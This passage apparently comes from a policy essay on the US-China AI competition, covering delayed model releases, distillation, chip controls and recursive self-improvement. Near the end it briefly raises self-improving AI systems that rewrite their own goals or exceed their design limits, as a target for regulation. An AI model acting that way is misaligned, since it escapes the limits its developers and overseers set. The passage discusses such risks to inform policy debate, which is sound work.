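In the second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but spend longer testing finished models before releasing them. As a simplified example, suppose an American company normally releases a model as soon as it is ready, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American company waits six months, the Chinese company can't distill the model during that time and might not match it until about 13 months after it was ready, which is roughly how long it would have taken without any help. The public would see newer models later, but the real gap between the two companies would not shrink and might grow.

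This reasoning depends heavily on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese developers gain by following. It also assumes that computing power will keep producing progress at the same rate, which recursive self-improvement could change. If American companies agreed to limit recursive self-improvement while Alibaba and Zhipu pursued their plans for it, a modest amount of Chinese computing power might produce much faster progress. The shortage of chips would still restrict how many experiments a self-improving system could run.

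Even a favourable estimate of the American lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because people fear China for reasons beyond benchmark scores. Her view would be tested if tighter controls on chips and distillation widened the gap to nine months, the top of Sacks's range, which Tom's Hardware says could happen by November.

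The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement than their accusations suggest. Amodei later proposed limiting its speed by law, and Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits. A rule along these lines would have to cover Zhipu's self-training models and Alibaba's plans for Qwen as well as the work of Anthropic and OpenAI.
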